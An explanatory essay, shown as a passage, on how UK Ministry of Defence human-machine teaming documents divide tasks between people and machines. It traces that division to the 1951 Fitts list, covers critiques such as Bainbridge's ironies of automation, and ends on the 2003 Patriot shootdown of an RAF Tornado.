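# The division of labour between people and machines in UK defence human-machine teaming

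## How work came to be divided between people and machines

Human-machine teaming is the UK defence term for combining people, artificial intelligence (AI) and robotic systems so that together they outperform an opponent. Building such a team means deciding which tasks people will do and which machines will do. Engineers call this function allocation, and they were doing it long before AI existed. Much of the later discussion goes back to a 1951 report on air traffic control by ten American psychologists. It lists six abilities in which people seemed better than the machines of the day, and five in which the machines seemed better. UK defence documents divide work in a way that closely resembles this list, giving judgement, the reading of context and the final decision to people, and searching, sorting, calculating and tasks that need speed to machines.

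The operator is the serviceman or servicewoman who works with the machine in a human-machine team, from a drone crew member to a headquarters planner. Planners work on courses of action, which are proposed military plans for reaching an objective, stating forces, timing, routes and risk. In the 1951 report, the phrase has only its everyday sense of what a pilot or controller chooses to do next. The machine side of the team is narrow AI, which developers build for specific tasks. The Ministry of Defence said that its 2018 concept for human-machine teaming covered only this kind of AI.

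Function allocation comes early in the design of a system. Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, describes how designers start from the goals the system has to meet, identify the functions that will achieve those goals, and then decide which functions people will perform and which machines will perform. *Modeling human-automation function allocation*, a paper on teams of people and automated agents, calls the tasks that achieve the goal "taskwork" and describes how dividing them creates a need for "teamwork", the extra effort of coordinating the team members.

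### The 1951 report

The Air Navigation Development Board, a US body that was developing equipment for air navigation and traffic control, funded the report through the National Research Council. The council contracted with the research foundation of Ohio State University, and the council's Committee on Aviation Psychology submitted the finished report. Paul Fitts, who ran the university's aviation psychology laboratory, directed the project and edited the report. All ten psychologists, who came from six private and two government laboratories, signed as joint authors and refused to assign credit for individual chapters, though later writers usually cite the report under Fitts's name alone. The group visited facilities and interviewed controllers through the summer of 1950, wrote a first draft in ten days that August, and revised it three times with suggestions from more than twenty-five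 other specialists.

The problem was congestion at airports. Aircraft from widely separated places arrived at about the same time to land on the same runway, the smallest space that all of them had to occupy. Controllers kept the aircraft apart by stacking them in layers over a holding area and bringing them down layer by layer, usually one aircraft at a time. Delays occasionally ran to several hours. In *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System*, Fitts, Frick and colleagues (1951) reduced the problem to two requirements, safety and efficiency, and expected the greatest gains in the following decade to come from better control of the area around the airport.

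Psychologists were consulted because the report was an exercise in "human engineering", a branch of applied psychology that studies how people and machines work together. They argued that any decision to build a piece of equipment depends on first asking "What should men do and what should machines do?" They sketched four possible answers for air traffic. Control might become fully automatic, leaving people only to build and maintain the equipment. It might be automatic with a person watching over it, ready to step in. Semi-automatic machinery might do most of the work while people performed certain critical functions, in which case research would have to concentrate on reasoning, judgement, planning and decision-making. Or people might keep primary control, helped by much better displays, computers and communications.

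The psychologists distrusted automatic control under a human monitor. People who are inactive for long periods grow bored and inattentive and sometimes fall asleep, and a controller who has not been following the traffic cannot make intelligent decisions about it when the machine fails. As a working principle, the psychologists proposed that machines should instead monitor people and make it impossible to break basic safety rules, such as by assigning two aircraft to the same block of space. They also thought people might cope better than machines with overload. Automatic telephone exchanges had broken down completely in disasters when, in the opinion of informed observers, human operators would have got at least some calls through. The psychologists presented this idea about overload as a hypothesis and asked for tests of it.

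### The eleven statements

The list appears in the chapter on these basic design questions, first with reasons and then as a bare summary. People, in the psychologists' view, appeared to surpass the machines of the time in six abilities:

1. Detecting very small amounts of light or sound. The eye can see a match flare fifteen miles away on a dark night. (Instruments, the authors allowed, could respond to wavelengths that eyes and ears miss.)
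2. Perceiving patterns of light or sound. People recognise their own car from any angle, in any light and under any amount of dust, and engineers had produced no instrument with that versatility.
3. Improvising and using flexible procedures. A machine would attempt only as many kinds of solution as its designer had planned for.
4. Storing very large amounts of information for long periods and recalling the relevant facts at the right time.
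5. Reasoning inductively, which means forming a general principle out of a mass of particular observations. The example was the original idea behind Einstein's theory.
6. Exercising judgement.

The machines appeared to surpass people in five:

1. Responding quickly to control signals, and applying great force smoothly and precisely. Even in ideal conditions a person needs more than a tenth of a second to begin moving a control. In one flight experiment, pilots who had been sitting blindfolded and disoriented took an average of 1.55 seconds, once they could see their instruments, to begin levelling the aircraft.
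2. Performing repetitive, routine tasks. Machines make fewer errors at these, give more uniform results and do not get bored.
3. Storing information briefly and then erasing it completely. People find the erasing hard.
4. Reasoning deductively, including computation, which means working out what follows from rules already given. People still had to supply the rules.
5. Doing many different things at once. A person who has to think hard is a "one-channel computer", able to work effectively on only one problem at a time.

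Judgement and inductive reasoning are therefore both on the human side. Fitts and colleagues defined judgement more narrowly than everyday usage does, tracing it largely to memory. An experienced controller facing an emergency that is not quite like any other draws on similar cases he has seen or heard about and applies them to the one in front of him. He can do this because people can store a great deal of information and recall the right item at the right moment, which is the fourth ability on the list. (The summary at the front of the report mistakenly prints "memory" where the chapter has "judgment".) This account leaves out values, authority and responsibility. Fitts and colleagues concluded that people with judgement are necessary to the degree that designers fail to reduce every operation to "logical, pre-set procedures".

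Every statement on the 1951 list compares people with "present-day machines", and both halves use the verb "appear to surpass". The psychologists deliberately limited the comparison to the machines of their time. They warned that nobody could foresee what machines engineers might build in the future, and wrote that no one had yet built judgement into a machine. They also separated what rested on good experimental evidence from what was, in their phrase, "little better than informed" opinion. The first objective of the research programme they recommended was to find out how the abilities of people and machines compare on the critical tasks of air traffic control, since there were few rules for deciding such things at the time.

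Fitts and his colleagues called their comparisons a starting point and said that much more specific information was necessary before anyone could determine the best division of labour. Others treated the list as a rule for dividing work. It became known as MABA-MABA, for "men are better at, machines are better at". *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (de Winter and Dodou, 2011) explains that, read literally, the list recommends automating the functions that machines perform better and giving the rest to the human operator. Whether the list is suited to that use has been disputed for decades, but it remains in circulation. *Function Allocation* (2025), a literature review by engineers concerned with the control of nuclear plants, returned to it in a search for methods that suit current technology.

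### Three rules for sharing out the work

The literal reading of the list is one of the rules designers have used to allocate work. Inagaki takes three such rules from a classification that the engineer William Rouse published in 1991. They are easiest to tell apart when applied to the same job, such as that of an operator at the console of an air-defence battery. A person or a machine has to search the sky, track every aircraft and missile on the screen, work out which are hostile, rank them by urgency, calculate where an interceptor would meet each one, decide whether to fire, and keep a log.

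Under comparison allocation, the designer gives each task to whichever side performs it better, which turns the Fitts list into a procedure. With machines of the kind described in the 1951 list, the computer would get the tracking and the interception sums, because they are fast, repetitive and simultaneous. The operator would get the contact that behaves like an airliner but is off its route, because making sense of it takes pattern recognition and judgement. The operator would also get the decision to fire, again because the operator is better at it. If a machine later became better at identifying odd contacts, the rule would give that task to the machine.

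Under leftover allocation, the designer automates every function that available technology can automate and leaves the rest to the operator, without considering which would do each function better. If software can classify contacts at all, it does so, even where a trained operator would make fewer mistakes. The operator might be left with unrelated jobs that no engineer has found a way to automate, such as telephoning a neighbouring unit about a missing flight plan and restarting the radar when it fails. The operator's share shrinks as engineers find ways to automate more functions.

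Under economic allocation, a designer who could automate a task may still give it to a person if automating it would cost more than paying the person. Suppose that software could keep the battery's log well, but fitting and certifying it would cost more than an extra crew member. A crew member then keeps the log. If the software becomes cheap enough, the crew member loses the task, though neither has become any better at it. Fitts and colleagues thought that for any fixed budget there was probably one most efficient combination of people and machines, but they left economics out of their report, along with most questions of training and staffing.

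The three rules can give the same operator very different roles. Designers who follow them also have different reasons for leaving the firing decision to a person. One does so because the person decides better than a machine, another because no machine can yet make the decision, and a third because the machine would cost too much.

Inagaki points out that these rules are all static, meaning that a task stays with the side it is assigned to. In an airliner, control moves between the pilots and the automation during the flight. Pilots usually steer and control height themselves during take-off, may hand height control to the automation in the climb, often hand over both in the cruise, and may take either back for the descent. Inagaki, following the engineer Thomas Sheridan, calls this trading of control, and distinguishes it from sharing, in which person and computer work on one function at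 the same moment, as when power steering adds to a driver's effort. The air-defence operator might identify contacts by hand on a quiet night and trade that task to the computer when forty appear at once. Engineers use the term adaptive automation when the system itself contains criteria for when the task should move, such as the operator's workload or error rate.

### Levels of automation

A person and a machine can share a task even at a single moment. Sheridan and Verplank proposed a scale of levels of automation in 1978, and Sheridan published a simplified ten-level version in 1992. At level 1 the person does everything without help. At level 2 the computer offers a complete set of options, at level 3 it narrows them to a few, and at level 4 it suggests one. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves. At level 6 the person has a limited time to veto the action before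 the computer carries it out. At levels 7 to 9 the computer acts first. It always informs the person afterwards at level 7, but does so only on request at level 8 and only when its program determines that it should at level 9. At level 10 the computer does everything and takes no account of the person.

A single number for a whole system leaves out a good deal, however, because a machine may do nearly all of one part of a job and almost none of another. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) gave designers a framework for choosing which functions to automate and how far to automate them. They divided what a person or machine does into four classes of function, each with its own level of automation: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and implementing the action.

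An aircraft's warning system can automate information acquisition by filtering what the pilots hear. If an engine catches fire during take-off, the system may hold back the fire bell until the aircraft reaches a height such as 400 feet, so that the alarm does not distract the crew at a critical moment. An airliner's collision-avoidance system automates decision selection. When it predicts a collision, it issues one instruction, such as "climb". Pilots are supposed to begin the manoeuvre within five seconds, though they may disregard the instruction if they are sure it is wrong. Inagaki puts this at level 4 because the system proposes a single action and cannot fly the aircraft itself.

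The same analysis fits the air-defence battery. Its radar may search without human help, which puts acquisition at or near the top of the scale. Its software may label each contact as probably hostile or probably civil, and show the evidence if the operator asks for it. To help choose what to engage, the software may list every possible target, or three, or one. The launcher may then wait for the operator's approval (level 5) or fire after a countdown unless the operator stops it (level 6). If the operator does nothing, the battery holds fire at level 5 but launches at level 6, although people might say in both cases that the operator has the final decision.

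## What UK defence documents give to people and what to machines

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Human-Machine Teaming* (2018) sets out the division of labour in detail. It is a concept note, a paper for people who plan future forces and write policy, and the ministry recommended it to anyone who wanted to understand how AI, robotics and data could change conflict. Two later documents deal with the same question. A short information note of May 2024 covers how people and machines make decisions together, and a concept note of September 2025 covers command and control, the work of directing and coordinating military forces.

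### The 2018 comparison

The Ministry's chief scientific adviser and the head of its concepts centre wrote in the foreword that machines "do not yet perform as well as a human brain". They said the armed forces would benefit from robotics and AI only by understanding the relative strengths of people and machines.

In paragraph 4.3 the UK Ministry of Defence suggests a rule of thumb for whether a machine can take over a task, based on how readily someone could codify it. The clearer the task's rules, its measures of success and the features a machine has to recognise, the more likely a machine is to do it well. The mental effort a task takes is a poor guide. Accounting, insurance estimation, legal document review and medical diagnosis are demanding and often well paid, yet in 2018 they were proving possible to automate. Waiting at tables and caring for elderly people, which often pay much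 less, were proving difficult to automate. The rule is close to the test of "pre-set procedures" in the 1951 report.

According to the comparison in paragraph 4.5, computer algorithms are good at sorting and searching through large amounts of structured data, such as documents and genetic records; at analysis that has a definite answer, such as counting, classifying and playing games; and at predictable mechanical work, such as manufacturing, flying and driving. They are less good at making sense of images, sounds and surroundings, at understanding a road scene or predicting how people will behave, and at dexterous work, such as handling objects that change shape. The comparison therefore counts driving as a strength of algorithms but not understanding a road scene, although a driver in traffic has to do both. Whether people or machines are better at a job can depend on how finely the job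 is divided.

The UK Ministry of Defence assigns the interpretation of context to people (paragraph 4.6). Computer algorithms struggle with uncertain and ambiguous data, so people understand context better and "are likely to continue to do so for a long time". Machines are also poor at nuanced judgement in complex or ambiguous situations. Judgement here means working out what is going on, not weighing one value against another or having the authority to decide.

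The explanation concerns how people and machines handle new problems. Developers program machines, or train them, on established data, and a machine tends to fail when a problem differs wildly from that data. A person can borrow from a familiar skill to approximate an answer, and even an imperfect answer is likely to work better than a machine's failure. Machines could make such substitutions only within narrow limits. Some also suffered from "catastrophic forgetting", losing a skill they already had when developers trained them on a new task. The 1951 account of judgement also relied on the recall of similar cases.

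Paragraph 4.7 therefore concludes that the last roles to be automated will probably be those that need versatility and an assessment of context in cluttered, congested places. For example, a soldier assaulting a building in a city has to keep judging what he sees, such as whether the figure ahead is a combatant or a child who has picked up a gun. He also has to open doors, climb ladders and shift debris, which people do almost by instinct but which were extremely difficult or impossible for robots. The Ministry thought robotic and AI systems were likely to dominate in simple areas of the battlefield that hold only combatants, where there is little context to assess (paragraph 3.12).

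Some of the UK Ministry of Defence's reasons for using people have nothing to do with how capable machines are. The Chinese navy once took an American unmanned underwater vehicle from the sea and returned it five days later. In paragraph 4.8, the Ministry suggested that China probably treated the vehicle differently from a crewed warship because the vehicle's status in international law was uncertain. It also thought that allies and adversaries were unlikely to see unmanned systems as a commitment comparable to troops on the ground.

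In paragraphs 4.9 to 4.11 the Ministry treats people's attention as the scarce resource. In trials that the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory and the company Qinetiq ran in 2016, operators coped with up to four or five systems at once if none needed concentrated attention. An operator could keep watching four video feeds from circling drones, but flying one aircraft through difficult terrain while avoiding threats took all of the operator's attention, and the other systems went unwatched. One person could control eighty or more drones when the swarm looked like a single object to them. The Ministry concluded that the team should be able to leave its machines on low-risk tasks that suit them, so that people are free for "tasks of importance" and for work that machines do badly alone. Under this rule, an important task goes to a person even if a machine would do it equally well.

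Commanders assess risk in context, and the Ministry says this "will remain a human responsibility". It does not say whether it means that people do this job best or that they have to answer for it, and it does not qualify the statement with a phrase like "for a long time".

### The limit in the preface

In paragraph 5 of the preface to its 2018 note, the UK Ministry of Defence said that it was looking ahead to 2035, but only for as long as the era of narrow AI lasted. It wrote that the note's assumptions and deductions "will no longer be valid" when, or if, artificial general intelligence approaches. The claim that people will read context better "for a long time" is therefore a forecast about narrow AI. Fitts and his colleagues similarly limited their comparison to "present-day machines".

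The trigger for the limit is less clear. The preface defines artificial general intelligence as a machine that can do everything a human brain can do, equally well. A footnote defines it as a machine that can apply intelligence to any problem without modification, whereas narrow AI must be modified to take on a new task. Neither definition settles the case of a system that handles many kinds of problem without modification, some better than a person and others worse. The Ministry did not say whether such a system would count as approaching general intelligence, or who would decide that the assumptions had lapsed.

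### Where the 2018 note parts from the list

In paragraph 4.4, the UK Ministry of Defence warned against leftover allocation, which means automating whatever one can and leaving people "to fill in the remainder". It thought forces that did this were likely to build systems that were cheap but less resilient or effective, and it repeated the warning among its main deductions. The same paragraph ties resilience to adaptability and to "understanding what humans are best at and what machines are best at". This is comparison allocation, the rule that later readers took from the Fitts list, so the Ministry moved closer to older thinking about automation when it rejected leftover allocation.

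The Ministry wanted the division of labour to change with circumstances, whereas allocation by the Fitts list is fixed. In the 2018 note, commanders raise and lower the level of automation as the context and the risk change, so the same drone might search an empty valley by itself but come under an operator's close control over a village. The Ministry also wanted systems to track the mental workload of commanders and operators and take over some of their work when they are overloaded (paragraph 3.11), an approach called adaptive automation.

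The UK Ministry of Defence also moved pattern perception, one of the human abilities on the list, to the machines. In paragraph 3.2 it expected machine-learning systems to increasingly outperform people at recognition and pattern detection. In paragraph 4.5 it conceded that machines were already overtaking people at some tasks it had just called difficult for machines, including image recognition, and added that machines do not tire or lose concentration. Its footnotes mention an AI that beat American fighter pilots in simulated combat while running on a computer that cost as little as $35, and DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learned chess to the highest level in four hours by playing against itself. The Ministry also cautioned that an AI had identified a picture of a panda as a gibbon, with 99.3% confidence, after changes to the picture that were invisible to the human eye.

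Like the 1951 psychologists, the Ministry doubted that people could supervise automation well. Automated systems tend either to fail badly at the edge of their abilities or to hand over the problem at the moment of greatest stress, to an operator who has not been following it and has no time to catch up (paragraph 3.9). People also lose skills they do not practise. De Winter and Dodou credit the 1951 report with identifying such problems decades before they became known as the ironies of automation. The Ministry's remedy was to design systems around searching and exploring, because operators stay more engaged when they are looking for something. Operators therefore get some of the searching whether or not a machine would do it better. Yet the Ministry also wanted people to oversee fast exchanges between rival machines and to step in when events go beyond what the machines can handle (paragraph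 3.13), which requires the vigilance it considered unreliable.

### The 1951 wording in a 2024 paper

The information note of May 2024 comes closest to the wording of the Fitts list. The Ministry released it unedited, as one of five papers introducing themes for a later concept note, and it is not policy. Its first paragraph assigns complex problems that suit analysis to AI, and situations of uncertainty to people, because they can decide creatively, by intuition and from experience.

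Paragraph 14 covers decisions involving both people and machines. People supply the context, goals and constraints, while machines process data, identify patterns and make recommendations. The paragraph supports this with a quotation, according to which people are better at improvising and using "flexible procedures", exercising judgement and reasoning inductively, while machines are better at responding quickly, performing repetitive and routine tasks, and reasoning deductively. All six items are on the 1951 list, in nearly the same words.

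The footnote to the quotation cites *A rose by any other name...would probably be given an acronym* (2002), a paper known for attacking Fitts's list. In it, Hoffman, Feltovich and colleagues criticised Fitts for concentrating on human shortcomings and for encouraging designs that merely patch them. They proposed an "un-Fitts list" that emphasises human adaptability and sensitivity to context. De Winter and Dodou count the paper among those that criticise the list for ignoring how people and machines complement each other.

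The quoted sentence therefore very probably summarises Fitts's position rather than the four researchers' own view. Its six items match the 1951 list, and none is distinctive of the un-Fitts list. Hoffman and colleagues were also classifying approaches to the design of complex systems of people and technology, which would give them reason to restate older ideas. If this is right, the 2024 note presents a comparison with the machines of 1951 as though it were a finding from 2002. The quotation omits the cautious "appear to surpass", the reference to "present-day machines", and the 2002 paper's objection to the list.

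### What had moved by 2025

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Developing Command and Control* (2025) lists the 2018 note and the unedited information note among the publications it builds on. It covers the period to about 2030. The Ministry said planning further ahead would be highly speculative, because technology and the operating environment are changing so fast that today's key assumptions will probably stop being true within the next decade. In 2018 the Ministry had looked seventeen years ahead. It did not say in 2025 whether the limit in the 2018 preface was any closer.

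According to paragraph 2.5, people "must remain at the heart" of command and control to provide judgement, maintain ethical boundaries, and provide resilience when technology is degraded or lost. Only the first reason depends on people doing something better than machines. Resilience, for example, requires people who can carry on without a computer, however good the computer is. In paragraph 4.17, the Ministry asks for "intuitive and experienced people" and for training in situations that have no right answer.

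AI has a much larger role than it did in 2018. The UK Ministry of Defence wants tools that help people make sense of ambiguity (paragraph 3.7), which had been considered a weakness of algorithms. Paragraph 4.19 lists critiquing, stimulating alternative views, and "spotting flaws in planning assumptions and logic" among the opportunities AI offers.

The first use is to understand stakeholders, the people and groups with an interest in an operation. An AI agent would analyse their culture, relationships and past behaviour and assess how they might respond to an issue. In 2018 predicting human behaviour was on the list of things that algorithms did less well. By 2025 the Ministry was calling the existing human assessments "very subjective" and limited by human cognition.

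AI could also help with operational design, in which planners work out how to reach a campaign's end state. The system would combine the mission's aims with intelligence and planning assumptions and propose decisive conditions, the situations a force has to bring about on the way to its goal. The Ministry's reason is that machines can work faster and consider more factors than human planners. In 2018 the Ministry already expected AI agents to support planning in future headquarters, where they might model threats and anticipate an opponent's responses (paragraph 2.13).

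In the last of the three examples, which the Ministry calls argumentation, software would convert planning conversations to text, track each decision and the reasons for it, detect inconsistencies in the staff's reasoning, and point to relevant law and policy, perhaps by interrupting the discussion. Part of this fits the 1951 list quite well, because finding a contradiction is deductive reasoning and the psychologists had also wanted machines to monitor people. The software would also stimulate alternative views, which fits less well because the list assigns improvisation and inductive reasoning to people.

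The evidence for these proposals is modest. The Ministry based them on a Defence Science and Technology Laboratory project, which suggested that such tools "could be plausibly created". When AI starts to contribute to a task, people keep part of it, because staff still receive the output and choose what to do. However, the Ministry expected algorithms to replace some command and control activities outright. Its overall aim, in paragraph 4.20, is a system in which AI enhances human thinking while a person keeps "overall control and accountability".

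### How strong the link to Fitts is

The Ministry does not cite Fitts in either concept note. The evidence that he influenced the 2018 note is that its statements resemble his, which is easiest to judge one statement at a time.

| Statement of 1951 | Nearest point in the 2018 note |
|---|---|
| People detect very faint light or sound | Robotic and AI systems will dominate observation (3.2) |
| People perceive patterns | Machines increasingly do this better (3.2, 4.5) |
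| People improvise | People adapt far better to new situations (4.6) |
| People store much information and recall it when needed | No direct counterpart |
| People reason inductively | No direct counterpart |
| People exercise judgement | Machines are poor at nuanced judgement in ambiguous contexts (4.6) |
| Machines respond quickly and precisely | Machines bring tempo and precision (4.9) |
| Machines do repetitive, routine tasks | Machines do predictable work and do not tire (4.5) |
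| Machines store information briefly, then erase it | No direct counterpart |
| Machines reason deductively and compute | Machines are good at analysis with a definite answer (4.5) |
| Machines do many things at once | People soon reach the limits of multitasking (4.10) |

Six of the eleven statements in Fitts's list have a close match in the Ministry's comparison, which puts the two about the senses on the opposite side. The resemblance is strong, but it does not show that the Ministry took its comparison from the list. De Winter and Dodou argue that the list works best as a theory that explains how people have already divided tasks, because it captures the main regularity of automation, which is that designers automate what machines do better. If they are right, a defence planner who had never heard of Fitts might well arrive at a similar comparison.

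The Fitts list was, however, hard to avoid. De Winter and Dodou cite a 1997 review of practitioners' opinions, which found that the list and its variants were still the most widely used technique of function allocation. The 2018 footnotes also include research on human performance, such as a study of operators' workload when controlling several drones. Christopher Wickens, a co-author of that study, also helped to develop the model of types and levels of automation. The Ministry therefore knew work from the field that Fitts helped to found, but this does not show that it copied his list.

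The evidence is much better for the 2024 information note, which shares six items and some exact phrases with the list, by way of the 2002 paper. The 2025 note shares little wording with the list, but is connected to it through the Ministry's list of underpinning publications and the decision to keep people central for their judgement.

### The five premises

The three documents make the case for this division of labour in separate passages, which together depend on five premises, the last of which is also the conclusion.

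1. People and machines have different strengths, and the difference will last. Paragraphs 4.5 and 4.6 of the 2018 note support this, though the UK Ministry of Defence limited the claim about the future to the era of narrow AI.

2. Judgement, context-reading and planning under uncertainty are human strengths. Support for judgement and context comes from paragraphs 4.6 and 4.7 of the 2018 note, and support for handling uncertainty from the first paragraph of the 2024 one. Planning has the weakest support. The UK Ministry of Defence wants AI to take part in it precisely because human planners cannot consider enough factors.

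3. Tasks can be split without changing what remains. Nobody states this outright. The Ministry relies on it in paragraph 4.11 of the 2018 note, where operators park their machines and turn to harder work, and in paragraph 4.20 of the 2025 one, where automation lightens the load on headquarters staff. Its own remarks in 2018 about fading skills and disengaged operators count against it.

4. A team that gives each task to the better side beats either side alone. The main evidence is in paragraph 4.1 of the 2018 note, on a 2005 chess tournament that two amateurs with three computers won. Paragraph 4.2 adds lessons from accidents with American automated air defences, from which the UK Ministry of Defence concluded that people guard against catastrophic errors by machines.

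5. So the person should judge and decide. The supporting passages are paragraph 4.9 of the 2018 note, on risk as a human responsibility, and paragraphs 2.5 and 4.20 of the 2025 one. In 2018 the UK Ministry of Defence saw that a person might decide in name only. It warned in paragraph 4.19 that if AI filters information until one rational choice is left, the result is "the illusion of a human made decision". It also allowed, in paragraph 4.22, that some highly automated weapons might one day comply better with the law of armed conflict, and that a state might then find it difficult to justify not using them.

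## Whether tasks can be split by comparing strengths

Premise 3 is that a task can be split without changing the part that remains. The UK Ministry of Defence relies on this premise whenever it expects a machine to take over the searching and leave the operator free to judge. The judging must then remain the same job, and the operator must still be able to do it as well as before. Whether the premise is true has little to do with how good machines are. It could have been false of the equipment of 1951, and its best-known critics wrote long before any machine could rival a person at judgement.

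### The objection to comparing at all

In 1963 the psychologist Nehemiah Jordan objected to the comparison, though De Winter and Dodou quote him as writing that the facts in every version of the list "are all correct". He argued that engineers who compare a person with a machine have to describe both in terms that suit machines. Once a human function is described that way, someone can usually build a device that performs it better, so the comparison leads designers to remove people from the system. Jordan thought that people and machines were complementary, because people are flexible but inconsistent while machines are consistent but inflexible, and that designers should ask how the two can work together. If a designer scores an air-defence operator and a computer on contacts classified per minute, the computer will win, but the score will not measure the operator's ability to notice something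 odd about the traffic.

James Reason, another psychologist, put the difficulty as a paradox in 1987. If someone can describe a task exactly, a machine should do it, and if nobody can, it needs the loosely defined flexibility of a person. Comparing strengths then adds nothing, because whether the task can be described already settles who should do it. The same objection applies to the Ministry's 2018 rule of thumb, that the easier a task is to codify, the better machines will do it, and to the 1951 report, as Fitts came to see. He wrote in 1962 that anyone who understands how a person performs a function has a model from which to build a machine that does it as well or better. Failure to build one would show only that psychologists did not yet understand the function. He also said that he had fallen into a trap by making a list, and called the effort "trivial and somewhat misleading".

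De Winter and Dodou reply that the paradox does not apply, because the 1951 list includes human abilities that nobody could describe mechanically, such as inductive reasoning. They also point out that the foreword to the 1951 report warned against relying exclusively on a machine model of human behaviour. This is a fair defence of the psychologists of 1951 but a weak one of the division of labour, since de Winter and Dodou themselves mention that machine learning has brought inductive reasoning into computers. A designer who leaves people a task only because nobody has yet mechanised it is practising leftover allocation.

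In *The ironies of 'human factors'*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) apply Jordan's objection to the whole discipline of human factors. They argue that engineers have always compared people with machines in technological terms, and so have treated the variability of human performance as a fault to remove. They see this variability as what keeps systems running, because designers can never fully imagine the conditions in which people will work, and people adapt to fill the gaps.

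De Winter and Dodou cite Price's 1985 criticism of the method, that the list gives no answer when a person and a machine do a task equally well, or when neither does it well. Working out within a minute whether an ambiguous radar contact is hostile may well be a task that neither does well. The list also leaves out fatigue, motivation, learning and the connections between tasks. To apply it, a designer needs the task-by-task measurements that the 1951 psychologists had asked for.

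Designers have struggled to use the method. Hancock and Scallen (1996), in *The Future of Function Allocation*, discuss the engineer Robert Fuld, who found formal function allocation a frustrating way to design anything, although major textbooks still championed it. Hancock and Scallen thought that a designer never knows enough about the situation to describe every task in the list's terms. Cummings (2014), in *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?*, judged that engineers had made little progress in sixty years on balancing roles between people and computers.

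### How handing over a task changes the rest

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the British psychologist Bainbridge made the most direct case against premise 3. She wrote mainly about industrial plants, where automatic controls keep a chemical or power process steady. Under what amounts to leftover allocation, the operator has to watch these controls and take over when they fail. Bainbridge showed that both jobs depend on what the operator used to gain by controlling the plant.

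One of these is skill, which fades without use. An experienced operator moves the process to a new level smoothly, with very few actions, whereas an inexperienced one makes it swing back and forth around the target. An expert who has spent years watching the automation may have become a novice, yet he will take over when something has gone wrong and he needs more skill than usual. Bainbridge reported concern that the automated systems of her day relied on people who had learned the work by hand, and that their successors would not have the same skills.

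Operators also need an up-to-date picture of what is going on. Operators of manual plants would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who has to step in at once has no such picture and decides on minimal information. He cannot build one up by watching either, because even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Some managers made operators keep a log to hold their attention, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

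Bainbridge concluded that automating the easy parts of a job can make the difficult parts harder. She called the Fitts list approach "no longer sufficient", because it ignores how person and computer fit together and how operators keep their skills and motivation. She also suggested that the most successful automatic systems, which rarely need a person to step in, might need the greatest investment in operator training.

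The experiments she reviewed had mixed results. In one, people controlled a single process better by hand, but in the more complex setting of a cockpit simulator they did better with an autopilot. In another, pilots using an autopilot reported planning less deeply when conditions outside the aircraft were abnormal, presumably because the autopilot was dealing with them. When the aircraft itself had an emergency, they reported planning more, perhaps because the autopilot freed them to think. These results give some support to the Ministry's expectation that automation will free operators for harder work.

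The effect of handing a task to a machine seems to depend on whether the operator learned something from doing it that the remaining tasks require. Software can take over an air-defence battery's log with little harm if people write down the numbers without noticing them. Handing over the classification of contacts would do more harm, because an operator who classifies contacts all night learns what normal traffic looks like and needs that knowledge to recognise an abnormal contact.

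Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, extended the argument from industrial plants to automation generally. They rejected methods that treat a machine as a substitute for a person in an otherwise unchanged job, an idea critics call the substitution myth. They argued that automation changes the kind of work people do and forces them to adapt their skills and routines. They also denied that people and computers have fixed strengths and weaknesses, since a new machine creates new ones, often unexpectedly. They wanted designers to ask how people and machines can get along together instead of who does what.

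Hollnagel and Dekker take an example from a 1996 study by Cook and Woods, in which hospitals introduced a new system for monitoring heart surgery patients on cardiopulmonary bypass. Before each operation, technicians had to plug in the cables, label every channel, zero the sensors and assemble the display that let the team follow rapid changes in blood pressure. Staff called this the "normal" screen, although it had to be rebuilt every time. The system took over some of the monitoring but also created setup work that nobody had allocated.

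The un-Fitts list that Hoffman and colleagues published in the same year sets out what people and machines need from each other. Machines are insensitive to context beyond the categories their designers gave them, so they need people to keep them aligned with the context, stabilise them when the world changes, repair their categories, and keep their model of the world accurate. People build machines to stay informed about events, correct perceptions that reach them through instruments, act as situations shift, and keep their own picture of the world current. Yet the list also compares strengths, describing people as highly sensitive to context and good at adapting to change, and machines as neither. Better machines could make these comparisons out of date as easily as they could those of 1951.

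### The Patriot shootings of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot air-defence system shot down two friendly aircraft, an RAF Tornado and then a US Navy F-18. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) is a first-hand account by an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who began working on Patriot in the late 1970s and led the Army's effort to improve operators' vigilance after the shootings.

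Patriot's radar detects and classifies objects without help. In semi-automatic mode the system fires only if an operator authorises it, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. The crew is supposed to add outside information, work out whether the object is hostile and a valid target, and decide whether to fire. This is close to the division the Ministry describes.

Engineers had adapted the logic of Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, an earlier American system designed to meet nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, among friendly aircraft and ambiguous contacts, where the logic was "brittle", meaning that it could not reliably handle unusual situations. The automatic mode also gave operators few points at which to influence an engagement. The Army first told crews not to use it. After using it against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991,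 the Army came to trust the system too much and reduced the crews' experience and training. Hawley warned against this in an unpublished paper in 1992. A member of the team that investigated the 2003 shootings later told him that he had predicted everything that happened.

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the RAF inquiry into the first shooting. On the night of 22 March 2003 the Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. Its flight path matched the profile the Patriot computer used to recognise anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar transmissions. The Patriot crew saw a symbol for such a missile coming straight at them. They interrogated it using identification friend or foe (IFF), a system in which aircraft reply automatically to a coded signal, and got no reply. They had about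 a minute to decide, and fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed, killing both men in the Tornado.

People made this decision, but they had almost nothing to base it on except the classification they were supposed to assess. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had no picture of the wider airspace. They had not loaded one of the codes that coalition aircraft used to identify themselves. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, probably a power failure that did not show in the cockpit. The computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and the RAF board thought they should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. FlightGlobal adds that the operators were newly trained and were monitoring up to fifty tracks.

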